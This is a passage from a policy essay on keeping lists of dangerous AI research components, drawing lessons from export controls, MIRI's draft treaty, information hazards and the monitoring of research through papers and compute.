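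The drafters controlled the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They took care not to control the software itself, since that might have made every traveller with an infected laptop an exporter. But the definition of intrusion software included programs that get around a computer's protections and change how another program runs. Security researchers routinely write such programs to demonstrate that a flaw is real. A researcher who sent a foreign software company a full account of a flaw to help fix it might therefore have been exporting controlled technology.

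When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of legal uncertainty over the entry. The department renegotiated the entry with the other members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt vulnerability reporting and cyber incident response. The United States published its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original entry.

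The exemptions describe activities because the code doesn't show whether its author wants to repair a flaw or exploit it. An AI entry on tools for finding software flaws would have the same problem. Security researchers could have pointed this out in 2013, but most of them heard about that year's entry only after diplomats had agreed on its wording.

### The American attempts to list AI

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Officials had to consider whether other countries were developing a technology, how controls would affect American work on it, and whether controls would slow its spread abroad. These are sensible tests for any component list, since the first and last are mostly about substitutes.

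That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) asked the public to help find such technologies in 14 broad categories. Under AI, it gave 11 examples:

| Kind of example | Entries in the 2018 notice |
|---|---|
| Methods | neural networks and deep learning; evolution and genetic computation; reinforcement learning; expert systems; planning |
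| Applications | computer vision; speech and audio processing; natural language processing; audio and video manipulation |
| Infrastructure | AI cloud technologies; AI chipsets |

The notice gave a single list, without the grouping shown in the table. It was only a request for comments, open for a month, and it left "fundamental research" outside the controls. Still, it would have been close to useless as a draft component list. "Neural networks and deep learning" covers nearly all of modern AI, while expert systems, which follow rules written by people, were most popular in the 1980s. The notice mentioned machine translation but not the transformer, which was then 17 months old.

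Export controls cover the two infrastructure entries more than the methods. The United States has controlled advanced AI chips since 2022 and now restricts some remote use of them, but none of the methods is under a general export control. This is weak evidence about which components matter most, because chips are much easier to count and stop at a border than a method such as reinforcement learning.

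The first AI control to follow the notice was very narrow. In January 2020 the bureau restricted software for analysing satellite and aerial images, but only if it met four conditions. The software had to have a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, adjust those examples for scale, colour and rotation, train a particular type of neural network on them, and use that network to find the object in new images. Exports to Canada were exempt. A company could easily tell whether its product met all four conditions, but it could escape the control by leaving out the graphical interface. The bureau put the control in a temporary category, whose entries lapse after a year unless it renews them or moves them to a permanent category.

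The January 2025 entry for model weights was much more ambitious, covering the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting any later training. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes several exceptions, including weights that a developer had already published and those of unpublished models trained with less compute than the published model that used the most. If somebody released a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, an unpublished model trained with 4 × 10^26 would automatically drop off the list.

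This was a clever way to keep the entry from going stale, and it was designed to avoid restricting models that had public substitutes, which would achieve little. But because it relied on compute, a developer could free a smaller, more capable model from control by publishing a large, badly trained one. Developers who built on published weights were also exempt if the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. Fine-tuning usually takes far less than that, so the entry would not have covered someone who fine-tuned a public model to carry out cyberattacks.

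The bureau believed that no existing model met the criteria, which is unusual for a control list. Companies could therefore prepare before they had a model that the entry covered. The entry generally didn't cover model designs or other code, so even this rule didn't restrict the methods of AI research.

The weights entry was never tested in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had given exporters 120 days to comply with most of the wider AI Diffusion Rule, and stopped enforcing it just before the deadline. The complaints reported in ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* were about limits on chips and the sorting of more than 100 countries into tiers. The weights entry seems to have been dropped mainly because it was part of a rule that was unpopular for other reasons.

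Removing the entry from the regulations properly took another 18 months. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* concluded that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule that had to be submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised at the time that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The Commerce Department had drafted a replacement rule on chips but withdrew it in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Exporters therefore faced an entry that was still in the regulations but that officials had promised not to apply.

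The November 2026 rule on remote access did not replace the weights entry with anything similar. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units on the bureau's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule exempts data centres that provide this computing power only for systems that rank or recommend products and content.

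Even the authority to make this list is in dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill, which didn't pass, to give it power over remote access. The bureau's announcement described the new rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that the bureau no longer fully controlled what went on the list.

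An entry's effect also depends on licensing policy, which can change while the list stays the same. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to sell certain chips to China, but this change did not appear in the list of controlled chips.

### A broad list with a narrow use

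Canada published a list of sensitive technology research areas in January 2024. Its AI entries are about as broad as the American ones of 2018 and include machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing and AI chips. If they were export controls, they would affect a large part of Canadian computer science. The government uses them only to decide on certain research grants. It refuses a grant if both the project aims to advance a listed technology and a researcher on it has ties to an organisation on a separate list, mostly of institutions linked to the Chinese, Russian or Iranian military or security services.

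A Canadian who wants to study reinforcement learning can therefore still get a grant if nobody on the project has those ties. Using an existing technology doesn't count as advancing it, so a biologist who analyses data with machine learning is also unaffected. These limits make the list's breadth tolerable, but the policy doesn't address dangerous research by people with no listed connections, or research with other funding. Its purpose is to keep certain parties from obtaining Canadian research, a narrower aim than preventing a dangerous capability.

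China's catalogue of restricted technology exports includes specific uses of AI. In August 2020, in the catalogue's first revision since 2008, the government added technology for recommending personalised content, among other entries. The change came in time to give Beijing a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok's American business. The US rule of 2026 exempts a very similar kind of system. Each country listed what mattered to its own interests, so agreement or disagreement between national lists is weak evidence of how dangerous a component is.

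### What a component list can borrow

These cases show more about how lists fail than about how often they fail. Auditors write long reports about lists that have stopped working, but when a nuclear trigger list stops a shipment, there may be no public record of it. Still, some of the failures have causes that a new list could avoid.

The makers of a list should first settle who has to consult it and what those people will do with it. The Defense Department had experts, a legal mandate and hundreds of data sheets for its list, but the intended users could ignore it. If a research institute starts an AI component list, one funder that agrees to check grant applications against it may be more useful than a hundred additional entries.

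A list's use should also determine how broad its entries are. "Reinforcement learning" is an acceptable entry if an analyst only reads the relevant papers, but not if researchers need a licence. Canada's second condition is a good way to narrow a broad entry, but any such condition needs testing against known cases. The American policy of 2012 would have failed that test, because it did not cover the mousepox experiment that had helped to start the debate.

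Entries with legal force should expire unless somebody renews them, as the satellite-imagery control was set to do. An important entry could then lapse because the office is short of money or staff, which the Defense Department's experience makes quite plausible. For a list that only guides monitoring, it would be safer to keep old entries and show when each was last checked.

A list also needs a general criterion. Exact entries let researchers know in advance what is covered, but nobody can write an entry for a danger they haven't thought of, as the nuclear and biological cases both show. The criterion could require researchers to ask for advice when they have good reason to expect that their work will make a dangerous capability achievable. Using it to punish them would be harder to defend, since reasonable people will disagree about what a researcher should have expected. The intrusion-software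 dispute suggests that the researchers who would have to comply should test both kinds of wording on their ordinary work before either becomes a rule.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A country that learned how to build a nuclear bomb still needed enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing these takes large facilities that other governments can often detect. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons therefore did not depend on secrecy alone. The US government also ran most of the early research. A "born secret" rule for AI would have to cover work already spread across competing companies and universities in many countries, whose researchers change jobs and often publish online.

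AI research is also harder to classify as dangerous or harmless. A nuclear weapon design has few innocent uses, and Ebola virus is dangerous in any laboratory. But most AI components are ideas with many harmless uses, and whether one is dangerous can depend on the model, the user and what else is available. Chips are an exception, which is why export officials have concentrated on them. Model weights and unusual datasets are partial exceptions, as long as no copies are in circulation. For all these exceptions, experience with lists of items is a fairly good guide.

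Encryption is the better comparison for techniques. Controls on it couldn't keep the mathematics secret, but for more than twenty years they affected which products ordinary people could buy. An AI restriction might likewise keep a known technique out of mass-market products for a time. That could hinder a criminal who relies on commercial tools, but it would hardly affect a government or a skilled group that can build its own system from published research.

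## Adding, grading, removing and disclosing entries

Someone who keeps a list of AI components often won't know whether a component is dangerous, whereas the officials who wrote the nuclear and biological control lists mostly knew that the things on them were. By the time everyone agrees that a technique enables a dangerous capability, many people are probably using it, so restricting it achieves little. The keeper therefore has to make decisions from weak evidence and revise them later. The procedures described here have no track record in AI.

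### An illustrative entry rule

A simple rule is to list a component if

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the component is enabling, *H* is the harm that restricting it would avert if it is, and *C* is the cost of the restriction. People pay that cost whether or not the component turns out to be dangerous. The rule is only an illustration, and so are the figures below.

Suppose the keeper is considering two techniques for the list. The first is retry scaffolding, which makes a model try again when a command fails. It very probably helps attackers a little, and thousands of programmers rely on it. The second is an unusual training method that has worked once, in a small experiment. It will most likely never prove useful, but it might let a criminal group automate cyberattacks.

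| | Retry scaffolding | Unusual training method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is enabling | 80% | 2% |
| Harm averted if it is | $10 million | $5 billion |
| Expected harm averted | $8 million | $100 million |
| Cost of restricting it | $20 million | $30 million |
| Decision | Leave off | List |

A keeper who listed whatever was most likely to be dangerous would get both decisions wrong.

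*H* is easy to overstate because a restriction usually prevents only part of the harm. If automated attacks would do $50 billion of damage and restricting the training method would prevent a tenth of it, *H* is $5 billion. If an equally good public method appeared, *H* would fall almost to zero, and the entry would fail the test no matter how dangerous the method was.

The keeper only needs to judge whether the probability is above the break-even value, *C*/*H*, which is 0.6% for the training method. Experts who put the probability at 1%, 5% and 40% would therefore all agree that the method belongs on the list. The keeper doesn't need to tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance, which nobody can do reliably in a case like this.

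The rule works badly when somebody claims that the harm would be enormous. If the averted damage is a trillion dollars and the cost is still $30 million, the break-even probability is 0.003%, and almost any technique passes. One safeguard is to require a written explanation of how the component could lead to the harm, naming the actor and the missing abilities. Another is for the keeper to fix the total cost that the list can impose on researchers and rank candidates by *pH*/*C*, so that anyone who proposes a speculative entry has to show that it deserves its place more than an existing one.

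The keeper also has to apply the rule separately to each possible measure. Reading new papers on retry scaffolding might cost $50,000 a year. If early warning is worth $1 million to defenders when the technique is enabling, its expected value is $800,000, so monitoring easily passes the rule even though restriction fails it.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

The entry rule doesn't account for the fact that researchers can release a withheld paper later but can't take back a published one. It compares a permanent restriction with no restriction, although researchers can also wait and find out more.

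Suppose publishing a paper would bring $60 million of benefits, but with a 5% chance that its method enables an attack that does $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million, so publishing now is worth $10 million on average, compared with zero for never publishing.

Now suppose the researchers can delay the paper for a year, losing $6 million in benefits, and run a test that reliably shows whether the method is dangerous. They would publish in 95% of cases and gain $54 million each time, so waiting is worth $51.3 million on average.

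If the test never gives a false alarm, it only has to catch about 13% of dangerous methods for waiting to be better than publishing at once. But if nobody runs a test, the delay costs $6 million and the researchers learn nothing. A temporary entry should therefore name the test that would settle the question and the organisation that will pay for it.

Waiting is also worth less if a rival team might soon publish the same method. If there is a 50% chance of this by the end of the year, the value of waiting with a reliable test falls to about $28 million. If the chance is above roughly 87%, waiting has no advantage over publishing immediately.

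Restrictions can also have lasting effects, because a researcher who gives up a topic may never return to it. Waiting is easiest to justify when the delay is short and someone is using the time to test the method.

### Grades, expiry dates and review triggers

An entry needs an estimate of probability and a separate grade for the evidence behind it. One more experiment shouldn't change a 5% estimate much if it already rests on ten experiments, but it should change a 5% guess a great deal. A keeper could use three grades:

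- **High:** independent teams have removed the component from a system of realistic size and measured the effect on a test of the dangerous capability.
- **Moderate:** researchers have measured a gain, but only in small models or on general benchmarks.
- **Low:** experts have written out a plausible path from the component to the capability, and nobody has tested it.

Monitoring alone would suit most low-grade entries, but not the unusual training method, whose expected harm justifies a restriction even though the evidence is poor. A reasonable compromise is to allow strict measures on low-grade entries for a short time, perhaps six months. The period should be a little longer than the deciding test takes. Anyone who wants to renew the entry should have to present new evidence or explain why the test is late, because officials will probably let entries renew if renewal is automatic.

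Some events should prompt a review of an entry before its expiry date. For example, someone may release an open model that passes a test of a listed precursor ability, a good substitute may appear, or an independent team may fail to reproduce the original result. Training runs may also grow, which can raise the value of techniques that depend on scale. The keeper should name these events in the entry when adding it, because they will then be harder to ignore.

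### Removing entries

A restriction stops being useful once the actor it targets has the component. But "widely known" is too loose a test for removing an entry, because criminals may be unable to get a published method to work. A stricter test is whether people outside the original team have used public code to reproduce the claimed gain. Large states may acquire a component years before small groups do, so an entry that names the actors it targets can be removed for some of them and kept for others.

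Once a technique is public, restricting it mostly burdens the people who obey the restriction, so a list-keeper should lift the restriction quickly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of American law, discusses a 1979 case in which a federal court stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter that gave the sources for the bomb's design.

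Automatic removal gives people who dislike an entry a reason to leak the method. The remedy is to remove the entry and still penalise the leaker.

Removed entries should go into an archive with the date and the reason. Anyone who proposes the same component again can then see why it was removed.

### Expert estimates and tests on past techniques

The probabilities have to come from somebody's judgement, and asking experts privately is a better way to collect it than a committee meeting. The keeper can ask each expert for two probabilities: the chance that a criminal group with $5 million will be able to automate a given attack by the end of 2028 if the method is public, and the chance if it stays secret. The difference is the effect of disclosure. The keeper then circulates the experts' reasons without names and lets everyone revise their answers, so that the most senior person doesn't set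 the result.

The keeper can also track how well each expert forecasts. A common score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, an expert who said 90% scores 0.01 and one who said 60% scores 0.16. A method can't be both public and secret, so no one can compare the harm that follows in each case. The experts should therefore also answer questions whose answers will become known, such as whether an independent team will reproduce a gain at ten times the scale within six months. Skill at these questions is some evidence of skill at forecasting harm, though it may not carry over.

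In a back-test, reviewers apply an entry rule to old techniques using only the evidence available at the time. For example, reviewers judging the transformer by its 2017 translation results would have put the expected harm near zero and left it off the list. They could then try a different rule, such as one that flags any method that works on several tasks and trains more efficiently in parallel.

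They would also have to apply the new rule to techniques that failed, because a rule that lists every technique will catch every success. Suppose a rule lists 40 of 200 old techniques, including four of the five that later mattered. It catches 80% of the important techniques, but 36 of its 40 entries (90%) are false alarms. Reading papers on those 36 techniques is manageable, but restricting 36 harmless lines of research may be too great a burden.

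Barnett's catalogue of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which Scher draws on, already provides a partial sample for such a test. But developers adopted all of those innovations, so somebody would have to add abandoned ideas of the same age. Hindsight is another problem. Any reviewer who knows the field knows that the transformer succeeded, so a test using obscure techniques would be fairer.

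### The draft treaty's restricted research

The fullest proposed design is MIRI's draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published it in November, with commentary, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards it, possibly for decades, but accept that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

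Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four categories:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing resources needed
- decentralised training methods that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the treaty's compute limits
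- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The treaty's Research Controls division would sort research in these categories into two tiers, controlled and prohibited. States would have to monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, teach, publish or host it.

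Scher and colleagues don't give a criterion for choosing between the tiers. Scher's 2026 paper on verification deliberately leaves open which research to restrict, and nothing on MIRI's list of publications in early November 2026 settled the question. The treaty therefore has an office to add entries under its headings, but doesn't contain any entries yet.

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, is exempt if it doesn't advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

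The treaty also has an "AI Technique Whitelist", and training runs between 10^22 operations and the cap of 10^24 could use only the methods on it. Officials would not have to recognise a dangerous technique in advance, because no new technique could be used in these runs until they approved it. This would also delay harmless techniques. A run of 10^22 operations takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so small experiments would not need this approval, although the research restrictions would still apply to them.

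Each member state would have a representative in the Research Controls division, which could redraw the categories and the line between the tiers as conditions changed or when researchers asked. If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General of the coalition's technical body could change the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

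The ordinary procedure needs redrafting, because Article VIII refers to the process in Article III, but Article III does not include Article VIII among the provisions whose definitions the technical body may propose to change. Article III also does not stop the Director-General from issuing the same emergency change again on day 31. The vetoes apply to removals as well as additions, so either power could block the removal of an entry that suits it.

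Domestic law could delay the effect of a change to the list. According to Mark and Scher, Congress would have to give an American agency new authority, and the usual rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. A change the Director-General makes overnight might therefore not bind American researchers until much later.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions as a whole. One is that research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, has a years-long record of solving problems. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys existing agreements for suitable exit conditions, partly because broad restrictions mean giving up the benefits of AI. Individual entries also need exit conditions, but the draft has none for entries made through the ordinary procedure.

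### An earlier and broader version

An earlier draft of the treaty is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Article VIII* of that draft has the same two categories for chips and calls the stricter one "banned", but otherwise covers much more.

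| | Book website | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency | Significant gains towards superintelligence, or dramatic savings in computing resources |
| Decentralised training | All such methods, and any optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities; methods designed to evade compute limits |
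| Paradigms beyond machine learning | A category of their own | Included if they would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt and encouraged |

Taken literally, the website's category for other paradigms would include a new rule-based program for planning bus routes. Scher and colleagues are more selective. They would restrict paradigms such as brain-inspired AI and fast genetic algorithms if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

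The versions may differ less in practice than in wording. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. That is close to the website's wording and much broader than wording limited by "significantly" or "dramatically".

The two wordings could treat past techniques differently. The transformer began as a translation system, so in 2017 it could well have qualified for the later version's exemption for specific applications. The website version would probably have restricted it as a cheaper and better way to train a leading type of model. The website version would also restrict FlashAttention, while the later version would do so only if a two- to fourfold speed-up counts as dramatic. The later, narrower wording would leave more harmless research unrestricted, but it would also miss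 more of the techniques that turn out to matter.

### Objections to the treaty's design

The vagueness of these terms is a serious problem because Scher expects that penalties could include prison. Scher and colleagues say the division would answer questions about the boundaries, much as American nuclear officials do for restricted data. They also worry that researchers would move to methods just outside a narrow definition. That is a fair reason to have an office decide new cases, but it does little to help a researcher who has to choose a project before the office replies.

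A numerical limit would be clearer. For example, the treaty could restrict any method with a compute-equivalent gain above 1.5 over current practice. But measuring the gain requires an experiment, which may itself be the restricted research. The limit could therefore work for finished methods but would be of little use for new ideas.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that compute limits can't hold without such restrictions. Outside monitored facilities, the draft bars clusters of more than 16 H100s (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025). If required compute falls to a third each year, as MIRI expects, that limit would have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. The argument is strong if that rate is right, but Forethought's reasons for expecting a much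 slower fall under a cap apply here too.

They also point to sudden jumps, calculating from the 7.2-fold estimate that the transformer alone delivered about two years of ordinary progress. Governments get some warning from slow improvement but may get none from a jump. However, the exemption for specific applications could let the next such invention through, as it might have done with the transformer.

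The restrictions could also hold back AI safety research, which often needs capable models and new training methods. The technical body could permit larger training runs for safety evaluations. Scher and colleagues let the Research Controls division decide how to handle safety techniques that also make models more capable.

Other objections concern the officials' power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of the treaty, such as the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They suggest shared control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon and think its owners could control it. It is less convincing as a response to ordinary abuses, such as a government getting a rival's profitable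 method classified as prohibited. Article VIII lets researchers ask the division to change a boundary but gives them no independent appeal, and adding one would be an easy improvement.

### Who may see the list

An accurate list of the components that make AI dangerous would help someone who wants to build a dangerous system. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave this kind of problem its usual name, "information hazard", which means a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

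Several of his categories apply to a component list. Printing a full training recipe in an entry would be a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. Naming an unpublished method could be an idea hazard, because a competent team may only need to know that the method works. Even a list of published methods creates an attention hazard. An attacker who might otherwise have tried 1,000 published techniques can start with the 30 on the list, and a more accurate list saves more time.

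Mark and Scher recount how American physicists during the war withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. A public list of sensitive topics that included graphite might have prompted the Germans to check their result.

Competing companies could also use the list to decide where to spend their research budgets, because it would show them which methods officials take most seriously. Bostrom calls this kind of risk a competitiveness hazard.

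Hiding the list creates other risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it, as when the British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher* turned a rather dull book into a bestseller. He also notes that limits on information have often served special interests, and cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that access to secrets brings status and power. A laboratory with influence over a secret list could get a competitor's open method restricted, and outsiders could not question the reasons.

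Errors also last longer when a list is secret. Auditors found the outdated microprocessors on the Pentagon's list of critical technologies because they could read the list and compare it with current export controls. A researcher who can't see an entry can't comply with it or point out that its key result failed to replicate.

A secret list backed by penalties would also raise constitutional problems in the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing a classification scheme for AI research could amount to a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before publication. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In the *Progressive* case, the court found that information about the hydrogen bomb met that standard, but the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no higher court reviewed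 it. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that no one had shown comparable destruction from AI. The break-in at Hugging Face the following July caused real harm, but far less than a hydrogen bomb would.

Enforcement can also expose secrets. Prosecutors who take a leak to trial may have to reveal more classified information to prove their case, so officials often deal with leaks internally instead. The keeper of a secret AI list would face the same choice whenever someone broke the rules.

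Bostrom outlines two responses but doesn't settle which is right. In one, society decides which research to promote or impede, and outsiders take part because scholars tend to favour their own fields. The other is a firm commitment to free inquiry because of the benefits it has brought. A list-keeper doesn't have to choose one response for the whole list, since some entries are much more sensitive than others.

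### Laboratories' private lists

AI laboratories almost certainly keep something close to component lists for their own use. Their leaders have called the methods on them "compute multipliers", meaning techniques with a high compute-equivalent gain. An error could waste an expensive training run, so laboratories have more at stake in keeping their lists accurate than any user of the Pentagon's list did.

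A private list is still a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory values a method for its effect on products and loses interest in keeping it secret once competitors have it. The laboratory might rank a cheap way to train a better writing assistant near the top and leave out a dataset that helped only with pathogens.

This secrecy slows the spread of dangerous methods, though that is rarely its purpose. Scher expects that if the leading laboratories stopped publishing and leaking, outsiders would have to rely on open research that is perhaps several months behind. He includes data in this, such as the practice environments used for reinforcement learning. But he warns that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge, which an engineer can take to a new employer without copying a file.

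A public list-keeper would learn a lot from these private records, particularly about methods that no outside study has measured. Collecting them in one place would be risky, because a file with the best methods of several rivals would be a target for spies. Knowing this, laboratories might report only their less valuable methods. It would be safer for each laboratory to report a broad category and the size of the gain, and let inspectors read the details on its premises. The draft treaty has a similar rule for training runs, under which inspectors could see code and data at the facility but could not take data away.

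### Public categories and confidential details

The most promising compromise is to publish the category and keep the sensitive details confidential. A public entry might cover "training methods that let a model find exploitable software flaws with little human help". The confidential part would give the method and dataset, the measured gain and the evidence. Researchers would know roughly when to ask for advice, while attackers would learn little they couldn't guess.

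Each answer from the office would still reveal something about the hidden boundary. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between about a million possibilities, so a patient attacker could map the boundary by proposing slightly different projects. The office could reduce this risk by accepting only detailed plans from identified teams and recording who asks what. An approved list such as the treaty's whitelist reveals less, because it names ordinary techniques that anyone may use, but readers might still notice that a well-known method was missing.

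The amount of detail to publish should depend on what is already public. If working code for a technique is public and its use in attacks is well known, naming it adds little danger and lets outsiders correct the entry. If only two laboratories know a method, the list's keeper should publish only its category and be slow to add more, because disclosing an entry, like publishing a paper, cannot be undone.

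This leaves the most sensitive entries with the fewest people to check them. The keeper could give full access to a small panel of outside reviewers who have no stake in the methods, and let them publish how many entries they examined, how many they rejected and how old the evidence was. The keeper could also publish the confidential part of a removed entry once it no longer helped attackers, so that anyone could judge whether the restriction had been justified.

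## Using a list to monitor research

Monitoring can begin while the evidence for an entry is still poor, because a wrong entry wastes little more than reading time. But methods are hard to track because they leave different traces as they develop. A method may start as a plan, turn into code and experiments, perhaps become a paper, and finally show up in a model that performs better than expected from its developer's computing power.

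| What to watch | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and public code | Who has made a listed method work, and how well | Unpublished methods, and published ones whose importance nobody has recognised |
| Research plans | What a team intends, early enough to change it | Accidental discoveries, and teams that don't submit plans |
| Computing use | Large experiments and training runs | Small experiments, and the purpose of a run unless inspectors see the code |
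| Staff | Specialists gathering in one place | People nobody thought to follow, and research by AI systems |
| Unexplained gains in models | That something has improved | Which component caused the gain, and any model the developer keeps secret |

Research plans give the earliest warning. Scher suggests that organisations capable of restricted research should register their plans with inspectors, much as medical researchers submit studies to an ethics board. He expects registration mainly to prevent accidents. It would also leave rule-breakers fewer excuses, since they would either have an approval to show or have avoided registering. But even an honest team can't reliably predict where its project will lead.

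Staff are easier to count than ideas. Scher thinks tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, although the estimates run from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whether they include every software engineer. Barnett argues that a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers for a secret project unnoticed. Monitoring staff would lose some of this advantage if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate, and most of it if AI systems took over the research.

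### Screening papers: an illustration

Suppose a monitoring office has 10,000 new AI papers to read, and 10 of them describe components that enable a dangerous capability. The office uses an automatic classifier. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 9 of those 10, and its specificity is 95%, so it passes over 95% of the harmless papers. These figures are invented, and they are better than most classifiers in use achieve.

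The classifier wrongly flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless papers, or about 500. The office gets about 509 flagged papers, of which 9 are enabling. Fewer than one flag in fifty is correct, even though the classifier is quite accurate, because enabling papers are so rare.

A second stage of review is feasible. At four hours per paper, one reviewer could check the 509 flagged papers in about a year. If reviewers were as accurate as the classifier and their mistakes were independent of its mistakes, they would flag about 8 enabling papers and 25 harmless ones. For the correct flags to outnumber the wrong ones, reviewers would have to clear more than 98% of the harmless papers they receive.

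Rereading the abstracts isn't enough, since whatever misled the classifier may mislead reviewers too. They need to look at the code, find out which baseline the paper used, and check whether a public substitute already exists. For the last few dozen papers, they may have to question the researchers or repeat the experiment at a larger scale. The office should also keep the final selection confidential, to avoid drawing attention to dangerous research.

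None of this finds the enabling paper that the classifier missed. That paper is one of roughly 9,500 unflagged papers, so checking 500 of them at random would give only about a 5% chance of finding it. Tips from journal referees would probably work better. The office could also rerun the classifier on old papers whenever the list changes, which costs very little.

A real office couldn't be confident in the 90% figure either. If it tested the classifier on ten past enabling papers and the classifier caught nine, the true rate could be between about 55% and nearly 100%. The test also may not predict how the classifier would do on the next important paper, which could look very different from those ten.

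### Experiments too small to notice

Monitoring compute use looks more objective than monitoring papers. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025), Barnett investigated how much compute researchers needed to develop the methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3.

He catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training that the developers of these models had used. For each one, he read the original paper, estimated the operations that went into every model trained for it, and added them up. He got some of the figures from the researchers. Separately, he recorded hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the team's chips could perform.

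The total for the transformer was about 4 × 10^19 operations. Eight Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could repeat all of those experiments in about an hour and a half.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount of training compute. Most of them are more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic. Because the result is mathematically identical, researchers don't have to train a whole model to see whether the method works. They may still need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which divides the contents of memory among the chips in a training run, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Five of the nine used more capacity than eight H100s provide. An inspector who counted only operations would miss these, but could use a register of large clusters to at least find out where to ask about them.

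About half of the catalogued innovations would still have been possible under either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total operations at the level OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. An office that watched only clusters above eight chips would therefore have missed about half of these methods when researchers first developed them. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size worldwide.

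New methods seem to be getting more expensive to develop. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the trend. A DeepSeek method from December 2024 took more than 4,000 times as many operations to develop as the transformer.

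If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to overlook. But the trends are a weak basis for a monitoring plan because they describe researchers who had plenty of compute and little reason to conserve it. Barnett expects that researchers under a compute cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and perhaps choose methods that need less compute.

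The catalogue also leaves out a lot of spending, because it doesn't count failed experiments, earlier work that a paper built on, or later tests that confirmed a method at scale. A whole research programme would therefore be more visible than these figures suggest. The result is also harder to extend because Barnett covered neither post-training nor the secret methods of closed laboratories, and many papers didn't report their hardware. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself.

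Compute monitoring would therefore miss much of the research that produces new methods, but it would detect more of the work to scale them up. It is well suited to list entries for scale-dependent techniques, because a team has to run large experiments to learn whether such a technique is worth using. For methods that work equally well at every scale, the office would have to rely on papers, code and people instead.

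### Checking compliance with a ban

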